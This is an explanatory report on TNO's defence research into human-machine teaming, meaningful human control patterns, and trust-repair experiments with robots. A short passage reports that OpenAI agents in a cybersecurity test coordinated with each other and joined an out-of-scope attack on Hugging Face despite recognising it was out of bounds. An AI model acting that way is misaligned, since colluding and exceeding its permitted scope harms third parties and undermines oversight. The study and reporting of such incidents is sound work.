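# TNO research on human-machine teaming and hybrid intelligence in defence

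## What TNO studies and its work in NATO research groups

TNO is the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. The Netherlands founded it in the 1930s to put science to practical use, and its customers include ministries, public agencies and companies. TNO's *Operations and Human Factors* describes how the organisation supports the Dutch armed forces with analysis and evaluation methods, models and simulation. TNO's Human-Machine Teaming department in Soesterberg studies how working with AI systems and robots affects people's performance, behaviour and motivation, and how to design the collaboration so that it goes well.

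A human-machine team, also called a "human-agent team" or "human-AI team", consists of people and AI systems or robots that depend on one another to do a shared task. For example, a soldier and a largely autonomous drone arguably form such a team if the soldier relies on the drone to pick out what is worth seeing and the drone relies on the soldier to indicate what matters, whereas a soldier looking through a rifle scope is not in a team with the scope.

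### The department, its people and its money

According to TNO's *Human machine teaming*, the department has three groups. Human-AI-Robot Teaming develops and tests systems that collaborate with people, such as software that adapts its explanations to the user. The Human Interaction Team, mostly designers and cognitive psychologists, works with end users on systems such as the information systems aboard naval ships. The third group, on control organisations, works on the staffing, working methods and layout of control rooms. Its recent clients include the Dutch navy and air force, Rijkswaterstaat (which runs the national roads and waterways) and the railway manager ProRail. TNO has laboratories in Soesterberg for human-AI teaming, telepresence robots and collaboration in virtual reality.

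Jurriaan van Diggelen's name appears most often in the defence work. He leads the defence research programme on human-machine teaming and a consortium on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI, according to *Speakers' biographies* (2023), issued for a webinar by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Several of his colleagues also hold university posts. In 2021, Jan Maarten Schraagen listed himself as principal scientist in the department and professor of applied cognitive psychology at the University of Twente. Mark Neerincx is affiliated with both TNO and Delft University of Technology, according to *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a conference paper by Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025). Esther Kox ran the trust experiments; her doctoral supervisors were José Kerstholt, who works at TNO and Twente, and Birna van Riemsdijk of Twente. Karel van den Bosch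 and Jasper van der Waa worked on experiments in which people and an AI system share moral decisions.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence funds at least the trust studies, which examine whether its own people can rely on technology it would later use. This is normal for defence research, but it still matters when weighing the results. The group of researchers is also small, and van Diggelen, Neerincx, Schraagen and van den Bosch have written together. Agreement among several TNO papers is therefore weaker support than agreement among the same number of papers from unconnected laboratories.

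### From tool to teammate

In *Meaningful Human Control*, a talk at a NATO seminar on command and control, Van Diggelen (2019) used the scenario of a swarm attack on a warship. The crew notices small craft moving towards the ship. Some are probably fishing boats, others are fast and probably attack craft, and a low, slow contact in the air is probably a drone. The crew has more information than it can process in the time available, and the opponent may be trying to mislead it. It risks killing fishermen if it fires too readily and losing the ship if it hesitates.

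Van Diggelen distinguished between the computer as a tool, as an isolated agent and as a teammate. In the swarm scenario, a tool would plot the contacts on a display and leave every inference to the operator. An isolated agent would classify the contacts on its own and deliver a finished list, regardless of what the operator already knew or was doing. A teammate would take account of the crew's workload. It might handle the air picture while the officer concentrates on the boats, then interrupt because a contact it had labelled a fishing boat has turned towards the ship, and explain why it changed the label. The officer might tell it that a local fishing fleet is due back at this hour, and it would have to revise its assessment. Each then depends on the other for something it lacks, and each can fail in a new way as a result, for example because the officer is no longer watching the air picture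 he handed over.

Hybrid intelligence aims to combine human and machine abilities so that the pair performs better than either alone. *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper on people controlling several drones together, describes it more loosely as combining human and machine cognition to improve decisions. The stricter definition is more useful because an experimenter can test it by giving the same task to the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, then comparing the results. The pair may not perform best. For example, if a person overrules a good classifier at the wrong moments, the pair does worse than the classifier alone.

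TNO's fullest statement of the idea is *Hybrid Collective Intelligence in a Human-AI Society* (2021), by Peeters, van Diggelen and colleagues. They sort the public debate about AI into three perspectives, which van Diggelen had presented in the 2019 talk. On the technology-centred view, the danger is a machine more intelligent than any human, and the remedy is to program human values into it. On the human-centred view, the danger is an oversimplified model with too much power, and the remedy is to use AI sparingly. Van Diggelen's example of this danger was Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, D.C., who lost her job along with 205 others after an assessment algorithm gave her a low score. She suspected that her pupils' previous school had tampered with its tests, so that their honest marks in her class looked like a decline, but nobody would explain to her how the score was calculated.

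TNO's researchers favour the collective view, which holds that intelligence belongs to groups of people and machines, and that putting AI into a team or organisation upsets the existing balance between autonomy and control. Van Diggelen proposed to address this by detecting undesirable developments and redirecting them. This is the least dramatic of the three positions and probably the hardest to carry out, because somebody has to notice a problem that no single component has caused.

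Human-machine teams depend heavily on calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the machine can do. If the ship's classifier works well in clear weather and badly in rain, an officer with calibrated trust relies on it in clear weather and checks it in rain. Trusting it moderately in all weather would not be calibrated, even if the average level of trust were right. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, an update for a NATO working group, NASA researchers argued that if automation explains the reasoning behind its recommendations, people can trust it more when that is appropriate and less when it is not, and can focus their supervision where it is needed. TNO has run experiments on whether explanations have this effect.

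### Two definitions of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people can make informed, timely choices that shape what an AI system does, and can answer for the result. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In his 2019 talk, van Diggelen described two opposing camps. One holds that battle has become too fast for human involvement and that artificial ethics could even make war more humane. The other holds that people must control each individual attack and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this. Almost everyone between the camps wants meaningful human control, but they disagree about what it consists of.

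One definition of human control comes from a NATO exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, to which TNO belonged. Under this definition, which van Diggelen presented, people have control if they can "make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", whether to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they do not. This requires that they are free to choose, can change what the system does, have time to decide, understand the situation and the system well enough, and can predict how the system will behave and what will happen around it. They may influence the system through policy, training, interface design or the organisation of the work, as well as through operations, and their choices may take seconds or days to have an effect.

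This definition is sensible but gives little help to an engineer building a ship's console. Whether eight seconds is enough for an officer to veto a shot depends on how many contacts he is watching, what he knew beforehand and how often the system has been wrong that day, and the definition has no rule for weighing these factors. Its breadth is another problem. Because policy and training count as influence, a navy could install a system with no veto and cite the rules of engagement the commander approved the day before as the human influence. That may be acceptable for a missile defence system with seconds to react, but for other systems it would be an excuse, and the definition gives no way to distinguish the two cases.

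The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had proposed a different account in 2018, with two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

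This account is attractive because it distinguishes control from direct operation of the system. A system that holds fire because fishing boats have entered the area may satisfy tracking even if nobody intervened at that moment. An operator who approves every prompt without understanding the system does not satisfy tracing, and the condition fails if nobody else in the chain understands it either. But engineers again lack numbers to work with. The account leaves open whose reasons the system should track when the commander, the military lawyer and the programmer would each have decided differently, and how many situations a tester must try before concluding that the system tracks those reasons. It also leaves open how much the responsible person must understand and who examines them on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out the conditions for control but did not specify a test, which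 it would be unfair to expect from a philosophical analysis.

As early as the 2019 talk, TNO's answer was to work towards a library of team design patterns for meaningful human control. These patterns are reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide, monitor and hand over tasks.

### The NATO groups

TNO connects much of this work with that of other countries through NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO). One of the STO's seven technical panels covers Human Factors and Medicine (HFM), and the number of each group under it begins with those initials. For collaborative research, the STO mainly provides a forum in which member and partner nations choose to spend their own resources on joint projects. The work of TNO scientists in NATO groups is therefore usually nationally funded.

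An early group, HFM-247, studied human-autonomy teaming, particularly collaboration that people can adjust as circumstances change. The NASA update on trust and transparency was a contribution to this group. At the HFM-300 symposium, TNO also presented a paper on design patterns and ontologies (formal vocabularies that software can process). By June 2019, the exploratory team HFM-ET-178 was working on control over AI-based systems. Van Diggelen's slides don't identify a chair but list six member bodies: TNO, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, NASA, Germany's Fraunhofer institutes and the Swedish defence research agency FOI.

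A research task group, HFM-330, continued work on the subject for about four years. TNO's role in leading these groups is only partly documented. In January 2023 UNIDIR introduced van Diggelen as chair of "several NATO groups on meaningful human control of AI-based systems", but did not give their numbers. HFM-330 fits that description and was active at about that time, so he may have chaired it.

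In October 2024 the panel held a two-day symposium in Amsterdam, HFM-377, titled *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, with 180 participants from 28 countries. The organisers wanted to separate the fear of "killer robots" from what they saw as the real difficulties, the speed and complexity of modern warfare. They warned that human factors might become "the first victim of speed (again)". Two versions of the NATO STO programme list Marlijn Heijnen of TNO as chair of the session on physical warfare. They also list van Diggelen, also of TNO, as chair or co-chair of another session, but differ on which one.

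Van den Bosch spoke on decision support and meaningful human control in multi-domain operations, in which commanders coordinate activities at sea, on land, in the air, in cyberspace and in space. According to the organisers' summary of the discussions, the difficulty for such support is working out which of the available effects is best and giving separate commands a common picture of the situation. It is harder to tell who has control here than on the warship, because the person who approves an action may sit in one command while the information behind it comes from another.

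The other TNO contributions dealt with influence on people's thinking rather than with weapons. *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (van Diggelen, Rowa and colleagues, 2025), written with three Australian defence scientists, examines foreign influence operations on social media. They expect AI to intensify these operations until human defenders can no longer keep up, so they propose using AI for defence too. In *From Exploitation to Augmentation*, Kox, van Riemsdijk and Kerstholt (2024) considered how AI affects the decision-maker's own judgement. They write in the abstract that software that profiles people and targets messages at them can manipulate them into choices that conflict with their true values. This is a problem for both definitions of control, because a person may have the time, information and freedom to choose and still be steered by somebody else.

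The symposium's organisers ended by asking for robust ways to evaluate meaningful human control, five years after the exploratory team had defined it. Of the 28 papers on the programme, two had titles about measuring team performance. Michael Tolston's was on drone control, and Andrea Krausman's was on a toolkit for assessing teams continuously. Michael Boardman presented the British paper *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which drew on HFM-330's work and gave reasons for involving people that ranged from system performance and resilience to safety, legality and ethical commitments. A measure suited to one of these reasons may be of little use for another, which partly explains why no single measure has become standard.

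HFM-330's report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026 (GovConExec, *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, 2026). The group distinguishes control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether it is direct or indirect. It treats control as part of a whole socio-technical system that needs attention throughout the life of the AI, and it offers 17 possible methods. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, these include design guidelines, metrics for situational awareness and organisational training. A "holistic bowtie model" relates the methods to one another, from the individual operator up to society.

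The group's 17 methods are more useful to the engineer with the console than a definition, because the engineer can try them. The group states that no universal solution exists, so someone still has to choose among the methods for a particular ship, crew and task. It hopes the methods will lead to further research on practical solutions.

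## Deciding who does what: team design patterns

TNO's team design patterns are reusable descriptions of teamwork. The idea comes from architecture, where Christopher Alexander's *A Pattern Language* catalogued recurring solutions for towns and buildings. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) presents each pattern as a table with a name, a description, a drawing of the structure, the requirements for people and machines, and the advantages and disadvantages.

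The drawings use a visual language that van Diggelen and Johnson published in 2019. In each frame, figures representing the actors hold up blocks representing pieces of work. Two figures under one block do that work together. An arrow between frames marks a change in who does what, and a dashed arrow shows which actor starts the change. Solid blocks stand for direct work, which brings the team closer to its goal. Patterned blocks stand for indirect work, such as supervising, standing by or handing over, which only helps the team work better. Moral work is shown in red and all other work in blue.

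*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, which include privacy as well as life. It requires people to make all such decisions, though machines may carry them out. In one example, a drone surveys an area at low altitude (a blue block) while a person watches for anything morally sensitive. Civilians appear, and in the next frame the person holds a red block, which represents deciding whether the drone should stay low and inspect thoroughly or climb to respect the civilians' privacy.

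Knowing which blocks to colour red is the hard part. Few people would say that a guided torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits the ship chosen by the crew that fired it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a particular acoustic signature has more latitude, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more still. Van Diggelen and colleagues place these cases on a spectrum and leave the boundary to expert judgement, so two designers could follow the method and still colour the same task differently.

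The tables are most useful for showing how the drawback of one design leads to the next design. Van der Waa and colleagues start with a person who supervises the drones' work and also watches for moral decisions. The operator is overloaded when there are many drones and gets drowsy when little is happening, so the drones end up making moral decisions by default. In the next design, the person no longer supervises the work, and the machine explains the situation when the person steps in, but the explanation may bias the decision. In a third design, the person does something else until the machine raises the alarm, hands over and helps to decide, but the handover may take too long. The last design uses value elicitation, which means asking people for their moral priorities and turning the answers into rules for the machine. The machine then decides alone, which the researchers considered impossible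 with the techniques of 2020.

This kind of drawing makes a designer include the handover, which a phrase like "human in the loop" leaves out. But the drawing doesn't show how many seconds the handover takes, and in combat that may decide whether the design works.

### Trying the patterns out

In *Teaming up with information agents*, van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht (2021) applied the patterns to software that collects and processes intelligence. They built a tool in which an analyst has to explain events such as the appearance of an unknown drone near a military site, which could be preparation for an attack, espionage or a false alarm. The analyst can work manually, leave everything to simulated agents, or work with them. Full autonomy was faster, but the analyst could not correct the agents' mistakes, use experience to guide them or keep them out of sensitive sources. The researchers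 therefore favoured collaboration, with a handover phase between manual and autonomous work. They had not yet measured which pattern worked best.

The 2023 chapter reports a study in which eight soldiers experienced a mission in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill, and returned a week later for a workshop on the values at stake. In the scenario, teams of three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots respond to an explosion in a block of flats, which may be an accident or an attack. Some participants did not want control to mean approving many of the robot's activities. Participants also said they felt less in control when they did not know what the robot was doing out of sight. These complaints conflict, since a robot that reports more also interrupts more. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggested settling more decisions beforehand. They had not yet chosen a pattern for the team, so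 the study produced requirements for a pattern and did not test one.

Other researchers have added more patterns. Van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, derived general patterns from four concrete cases. Schraagen, Barnhoorn and van Schendel designed patterns that show members of several mixed teams, in real time, how they depend on one another. Outside TNO, *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) suggests using patterns to modernise the work of military headquarters staff. TU Delft's overview page, *Team Design Patterns*, calls a pattern "proto" while it is under construction and "grounded" once it has been validated, for instance in an experiment. Few patterns have reached the grounded stage, although Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, compared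 three team designs for pandemic triage.

### The five control patterns

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025), a paper for a 2024 conference, sets out the scheme that matters most for defence. It starts from three design choices: what people control, when they control it and who does the controlling. Each choice has three options, which makes 27 combinations. In one of them, driver and car steer together in real time, as with a lane assistant. The researchers select five combinations. They concede that the selection "may seem somewhat arbitrary", but say it covers the main classes of military system under debate.

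| Control pattern | What people control | When | Who controls | What people must have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time | The machine's actions | During the task | One person | Situation awareness |
| 2. Distributed real-time | The machine's actions | During the task | Several people | Shared situation awareness |
| 3. Prior | The machine's actions | Before the task | One person | Anticipatory awareness |
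| 4. Goal-based | The machine's goal | Before the task | One person | Anticipatory awareness and system understanding |
| 5. Teaming | The joint activity | On and off throughout | People and machines | Justified team trust |

In control pattern 1, the machine responds at once to a person who understands its surroundings and what it is doing. Van Diggelen and colleagues extend situation awareness to include ethical and legal matters, such as who an action would affect. Their example is a small reconnaissance drone with a single operator, who has to weigh civilians' privacy against the mission. The operator loses control if the radio link fails or if more is happening than one person can follow.

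Control pattern 2 spreads this load across a crew. A pilot and a sensor operator fly the Reaper, a large armed drone, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each person needs to know only part of the situation as long as the group knows all of it, so the team can lose control if something the analyst notices doesn't reach the pilot. The paper concludes that the Reaper's design preserves control, citing the crew's training, the sharp video and the secure link. These are reasons to expect control, but a record of how crews performed would be better evidence.

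With control pattern 3, a person gives precise instructions and the machine carries them out later without further contact. The person needs anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine future situations, including ones that do not follow from the present. The example is the Harpy, a munition that circles for up to two hours looking for a radar with a given signature and then attacks it. The user therefore has to predict only two hours ahead, and the weapon is not meant for cities. Even so, an enemy could move a radar next to a shelter in that time, and its signature would be the same. The user loses control whenever the machine encounters a situation that differs in a morally important way from the one the user imagined.

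In control pattern 4, the person supplies a goal and the machine chooses the actions. The person must also understand how the system turns goals into actions, though not how its neural network works. A driver who enters a destination, for example, knows roughly what a navigation system will do. Van Diggelen and colleagues contrast this with the fictional tiny drones in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign film, which kill people whose photographs someone has uploaded. An operator would have to know whether a drone attacks a target among bystanders, or someone who merely looks like the target. They think an operator is unlikely to know this, and call the weapon insufficiently controllable and unethical. They argue that trusting the manufacturer would not help, because the manufacturer is just as unaware of the particular situation.

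In control pattern 5, teamwork, humans and machines coordinate when the task needs it and work without communicating in between. In the paper's example, two soldiers wait at the rear of a building while two robot dogs search it. One robot finds a hidden compartment, and the other uses thermal imaging to spot an insurgent in a closet. The soldiers need justified trust that the robots will pursue the right goals and make contact when they should. The soldiers lose control if that trust is mistaken, or if they disengage so far that they can't step back in.

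### Choosing a pattern: the drone over the village

Higher-numbered patterns are harder to design and test, and they make it harder to say who is responsible. They are not necessarily better, so the rule is to choose one only for a compelling reason. Van Diggelen and colleagues name four such reasons: a tempo too fast for people, the need for radio silence, poor communications, and more machines than people can steer. Unpredictability and high risk favour a lower-numbered pattern.

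The paper illustrates prior control with a mission in which a person at a base instructs a drone to photograph a village from low altitude, on a route that avoids the sacred buildings. The person makes the moral decision before take-off and, if the village is as expected, remains in control for the whole flight without intervening. Then a funeral procession comes along the route. The instructions don't cover this, so the drone flies low over the mourners as ordered.

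The researchers attribute this to an error in anticipatory awareness that could cause a loss of control. That explanation fits their definition but is awkward for an assessor, because nobody can be sure before the flight whether the operator will be in control. The assessor can only consider how far the setting limits surprises, for instance because the flight is short or little happens in the area.

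The other patterns would handle the procession differently. Under control pattern 1, an operator watching the video could turn the drone away, if the link held and the operator recognised a funeral. Under control pattern 2, an analyst who knows the region might recognise a funeral where the pilot sees only a crowd. With goal-based control, the drone plans its own route, so the person must know beforehand whether it would avoid a group of mourners or fly closer for a better picture. A drone acting as a real teammate would notice that the gathering did not fit the briefing, ask about it, and photograph other streets while it waited. Under the selection rule, the designer should use real-time control here unless jamming, secrecy or the number of drones prevents it, and saving an operator's time is not a listed exception.

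### When the task is fast and unpredictable

The rule gives no clear answer when a task is both too fast for people and hard to predict. Control patterns 1 and 2 fail because people cannot react in time, and patterns 3 and 4 fail because nobody can foresee the situation well enough. That leaves teaming, which the same paper calls "not yet feasible". If the task involves moral decisions, the scheme implies that a force should not deploy the system in that setting.

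In a chapter that predates the 2024 paper, Van Diggelen and colleagues argued that each system is morally acceptable only under certain conditions, and that a system with no such conditions is effectively banned. For most systems, they preferred restricting the context of use to a ban. Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that can fire on its own, does so only in open water against fast incoming missiles. It is as fast as any weapon in the debate, but its targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm in open water. They also warned that a commander's refusal to deploy a robot has a moral downside if soldiers come under fire as a result.

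The conclusion is weaker for tasks that have a harmless default. In one pattern in the chapter, the machine recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a person. A camera drone could climb away and wait for an answer, provided it could detect that something was wrong, and would lose only a few photographs. A ship under missile attack has no harmless default, because holding fire may also kill people.

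TNO's latest work divides decisions between a person and the automation. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) designed patterns for uncrewed naval boats. They showed two naval experts interfaces for two of the patterns, in a scenario that grew more urgent. In one pattern the automation proposed tasks for a person to choose from, and in the other it pursued goals and a person could correct it afterwards. The experts saw strengths in both, so the researchers combined them and consulted two more experts. In the combined pattern the automation gathers and interprets data and manoeuvres on its own, but proposes any dangerous or escalatory action to a person. This saves time when little is at stake, but the operator may lose track of which mode the boat is in.

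Four experts can improve a design but cannot establish that it works. The pattern's main table requires human approval before a safety-critical action, but the accompanying interaction pattern, which the researchers label a concept, also lets the action proceed when a visible countdown runs out. This means that an overloaded officer can approve the action by not responding.

In 2019 another TNO group, Elands, Huizing and colleagues, proposed settling moral questions in advance through a goal function, a formula that gives a weight to each aim. The legislator sets the ethical part, and the commander adds the mission's aims within the rules of engagement. The system then calculates the best course of action and explains it to the commander, who may veto or abort it but may have to justify doing so in court. Hard-coded red lines are optional. The approach resembles control pattern 4 with a veto,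 except that the machine weighs one value against another, which the 2023 chapter mostly reserves for people. It also requires foresight, because the formula protects the mourners only if somebody gave them weight and the drone can recognise them. Elands and colleagues said their claims still needed validation.

### Is teaming still out of reach?

In 2024, van Diggelen and colleagues wrote that the most sophisticated systems were only beginning to show elementary team behaviour. AI agents have since become far better at finishing long tasks, but that does not make them good teammates. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 240 tasks. To separate teamwork from the ability to finish tasks, they scored each model's teamwork only on tasks it could solve alone. A scripted teammate then caused trouble, for example by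 pressing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a key fact.

The best model scored 82.2 out of 100, so the description "elementary" is out of date. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests on resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct, but they did worse at noticing things nobody had pointed out. In a closer study, three of the leading models acted on an unassigned need in 92% of runs on a quiet day and 72% on a busy one, which is more like most military operations. The leading models also did worse after handovers. When they took over work in which a weaker model had cheated or endorsed misconduct, they passed 81% of the tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves.

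Willingness to cooperate can also be dangerous. Wu and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, although they recognised that the attack was out of scope. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed this partly to the agents' inclination to help their peers. A soldier would need to trust a machine teammate to refuse as well as to help.

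None of this tests control pattern 5 directly, because the live partners in the benchmark were language models and the tasks involved no robots or soldiers. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) reports that many agents working with people still respond to instructions and do not actively infer what their partners intend. Anthia Solaki, who works on this problem at TNO, wants to give machines a "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others know, believe or intend. In an interview for TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), she says that slight changes to tasks requiring this ability can dramatically alter a language model's output. A soldier could hardly justify trusting a teammate whose understanding of a situation depended on how someone worded it.

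## Explaining the machine's behaviour and calibrating trust

Control pattern 5 requires justified team trust, and the other patterns require something close to it. An operator who cannot inspect how a classifier works has to judge it by its record and whatever information it provides. In its experiments, TNO has studied in more depth how explanations restore trust than whether they lower it when a machine deserves less.

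### Three kinds of explanation

TNO works with three kinds of explanation, which give the machine's confidence, the features it weighed, or its reason for choosing one option over another. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Delft University of Technology, counts all three among the most common in the field. Its link with TNO is the supervising professor, Mark Neerincx, though it lists only his Delft post.

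Suppose the warship's classifier labels a contact as a fishing boat. A confidence explanation gives the probability that the label is right, say 80%, which helps the officer decide whether to accept it or send someone to look through binoculars. A feature explanation lists the features that most influenced the label, such as a low speed and a wandering course. The officer can then predict how the classifier will label the next slow boat, and may notice a bias. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the classifier chose this label over another, for instance that an attack craft would have turned towards the ship by now. The officer can check that reasoning against what he knows of the opponent.

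Each kind of explanation can also mislead the officer. The 80% is useful only if about eight in ten such labels are right, and a classifier trained in clear weather may still report 80% in rain, even if it is right less often. A list of features can make a crude system seem to understand the sea. For roughly this reason, Verhagen expected feature explanations to cause overtrust, though this was a hypothesis, not a result. A contrastive explanation covers only the alternative it uses. The officer learns why the classifier chose "fishing boat" over "attack craft", but not whether the fishing boat is laying mines.

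Explanations also take time to read, and experts under time pressure in TNO's triage experiments seldom read them. According to Verhagen, fewer than 1% of studies on explainable AI examine how well explanations work for the people who receive them.

### Trust as three judgements

Esther Kox's experiments use a model of trust that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995 for relations within organisations. The model divides trustworthiness into three judgements about a partner. Ability is whether the partner has the skills and knowledge for the task, benevolence is whether their priorities match yours and include your welfare, and integrity is whether they keep to principles you find acceptable. A partner can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, the best scout in a platoon may still take risks with other people's lives.

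Some researchers object to speaking of a robot's benevolence, because a robot has no intentions. In a 2004 review, Lee and See instead described trust in automation in terms of performance, purpose and process. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), kept the older terms, including benevolence, so they could ask the same questions about human and robot partners. They accept that a robot's apparent intentions are those of its designers, so a low benevolence score may partly reflect what people think of the designers.

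Trust also has a cycle in which it forms, some event violates it, and the partner may then try to repair it. In three of the four experiments below, participants rate their trust after good advice, after an unpleasant surprise, and after the partner has had a chance to explain or apologise.

### Apologies and percentages

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, had 66 people, most of them students, play a game resembling a first-person shooter. The players were short of ammunition and had to get back to base quickly while avoiding the enemy. A robot, secretly operated by an experimenter in the next room, advised them by voice. Its first warning of enemies was correct. It then reported detecting none, but an enemy appeared.

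Afterwards, every participant heard that the advice had been wrong. Some also heard an explanation that the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon, which had caused the classifier's error. Others heard an apology ("I am really sorry"), both the explanation and the apology, or neither.

On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 and then rose to 4.44. Kox and colleagues concluded that trust recovered significantly only when the apology expressed regret, and more strongly when it also contained an explanation. In their detailed figures, the recovery was clear for regret with an explanation (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change), but regret alone narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056, against 0.05).

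The groups that heard regret had already lost more trust before they heard it, so they had more trust to regain. Everything up to that point had been identical for all participants. Kox and colleagues also point out that the group that heard neither regret nor an explanation ended with more trust than the group that heard both. The apology did not significantly change participants' stated willingness to follow the next piece of advice. In the debriefing, some participants found the explanation reassuring. Others became suspicious of a machine working at the edge of its abilities, and their trust may have been better calibrated.

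*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) also tested a message given before the failure. Because the pandemic forced the experiment online, 64 civilians and 65 military participants watched videos of someone searching two abandoned houses with a scouting drone. In one house the drone's advice included how certain it was, for example that it had detected clearance "with 70% certainty", and in the other it did not. On the second floor of each house the drone failed to warn of danger, and the searcher ran into a thief or a smoking bomb, neither of which did any harm. Half the participants then heard an apology that blamed a camera fault and expressed regret, while the other half heard nothing.

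The percentages raised average trust in both groups, from 3.36 to 3.62 on a six-point scale among civilians and from 3.35 to 3.54 among military participants. Among civilians, they also reduced the drop in trust after the error. The apology also helped civilians, whose trust rose by 0.80 with it and 0.34 without it.

Neither the smaller fall in trust nor the effect of the apology was significant among the military participants. In a debriefing, some of them said that colleagues do say "I was wrong" but that "I am sorry" is uncommon. Designers should take that seriously, but it is not firm evidence of a cultural difference. Kox and colleagues analysed the groups separately, and finding a significant effect in only one group does not establish that the two groups differ.

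### An unexpected detour

A robot that chooses its own way to a goal, as in control pattern 4, can surprise people without making a mistake. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) sent 82 participants, mostly students, with a robot dog to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies at a fixed time. In training, the robot led them across a bridge, but during the mission it left the agreed route. Half the participants heard regular updates, which explained that the robot had changed course because the river had dried up and opened a faster route. The other half received no updates. At the end, on-screen text told some participants that they had arrived two minutes early, and others that quicksand in the riverbed had made them miss the drop.

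Trust stayed level among participants who heard the robot explain its detour and fell among the others, leaving a gap of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The updates did not measurably add to participants' workload. The outcome mattered at least as much, since trust ended 1.6 points higher after success than after failure. The explanation did not reduce the effect of failure on trust, although Kox and colleagues had expected it to. Final trust in the robot that explained its detour and failed did not differ significantly from that in the silent robot that succeeded.

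The explanation steadied participants' trust whether or not it was correct, which is a problem if explanations are meant to calibrate trust. Participants in the failed missions heard the same explanation as the others, but theirs was wrong because the riverbed had not dried out fully. Until the text revealed the quicksand, their trust did not differ significantly from that of participants for whom the explanation was true. They could not check it because they could not see the river when the robot turned off the route.

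### Error or deliberate choice

The 2025 study compared a partner that makes a mistake with one that knowingly takes a risk. Kox and colleagues sent 44 students, nearly all Dutch, on two simulated reconnaissance missions of about twelve minutes each, one in a forest and one in a deserted village. The students had to look for enemy troops in an area with hidden explosives while staying close to a partner whose sensor could detect the explosives. The partner was a human soldier on the screen for 22 students and a four-legged robot for the other 22. An experimenter in an adjacent room steered both partners. The students with the human partner met this person beforehand, while those with the robot believed it was acting on its own.

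In each mission the partner first led the student safely around an explosive. After the next instruction another explosive went off a few metres ahead, which was startling but harmless. The partner then explained what had happened. In one mission it reported an error, saying "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it said it had chosen to advise the quickest route because the team was losing time. Both messages acknowledged the danger to the student. About half the students heard the error explanation in their first mission and the rest in their second. The table gives their average ratings on five-point scales, with human and robot partners combined.

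| Explanation | Judgement | After good advice | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ability partly recovered after both explanations. After the error explanation, benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. After the choice explanation, integrity hardly changed and benevolence fell further. The students also liked the partner less when it had made a choice, though they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

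The experiment found no difference between human and robot partners. Kox and colleagues had expected one, because earlier research suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. The students seemed to judge both by intention. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference, because it had only 22 students per partner and both partners appeared as characters in a game.

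The two scripts differed in more than the cause of the explosion. In the error message, the partner said "I failed to advise you correctly", which is close to an apology, whereas in the choice message it defended the decision. Part of the contrast may therefore be between admitting fault and justifying oneself. The study also had no condition in which the partner stayed silent. Since the civilians in the 2022 study regained some trust without an apology, some of the recovery here might have happened without either message.

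Kox and colleagues suggest that soldiers, who may have learned to put the mission before their own safety, might hold the choice against the partner less than the student participants did. They also note that participants learned the partner's priorities only after the explosion, and that a briefing beforehand might have led to a milder reaction.

### Does the restored trust match the machine?

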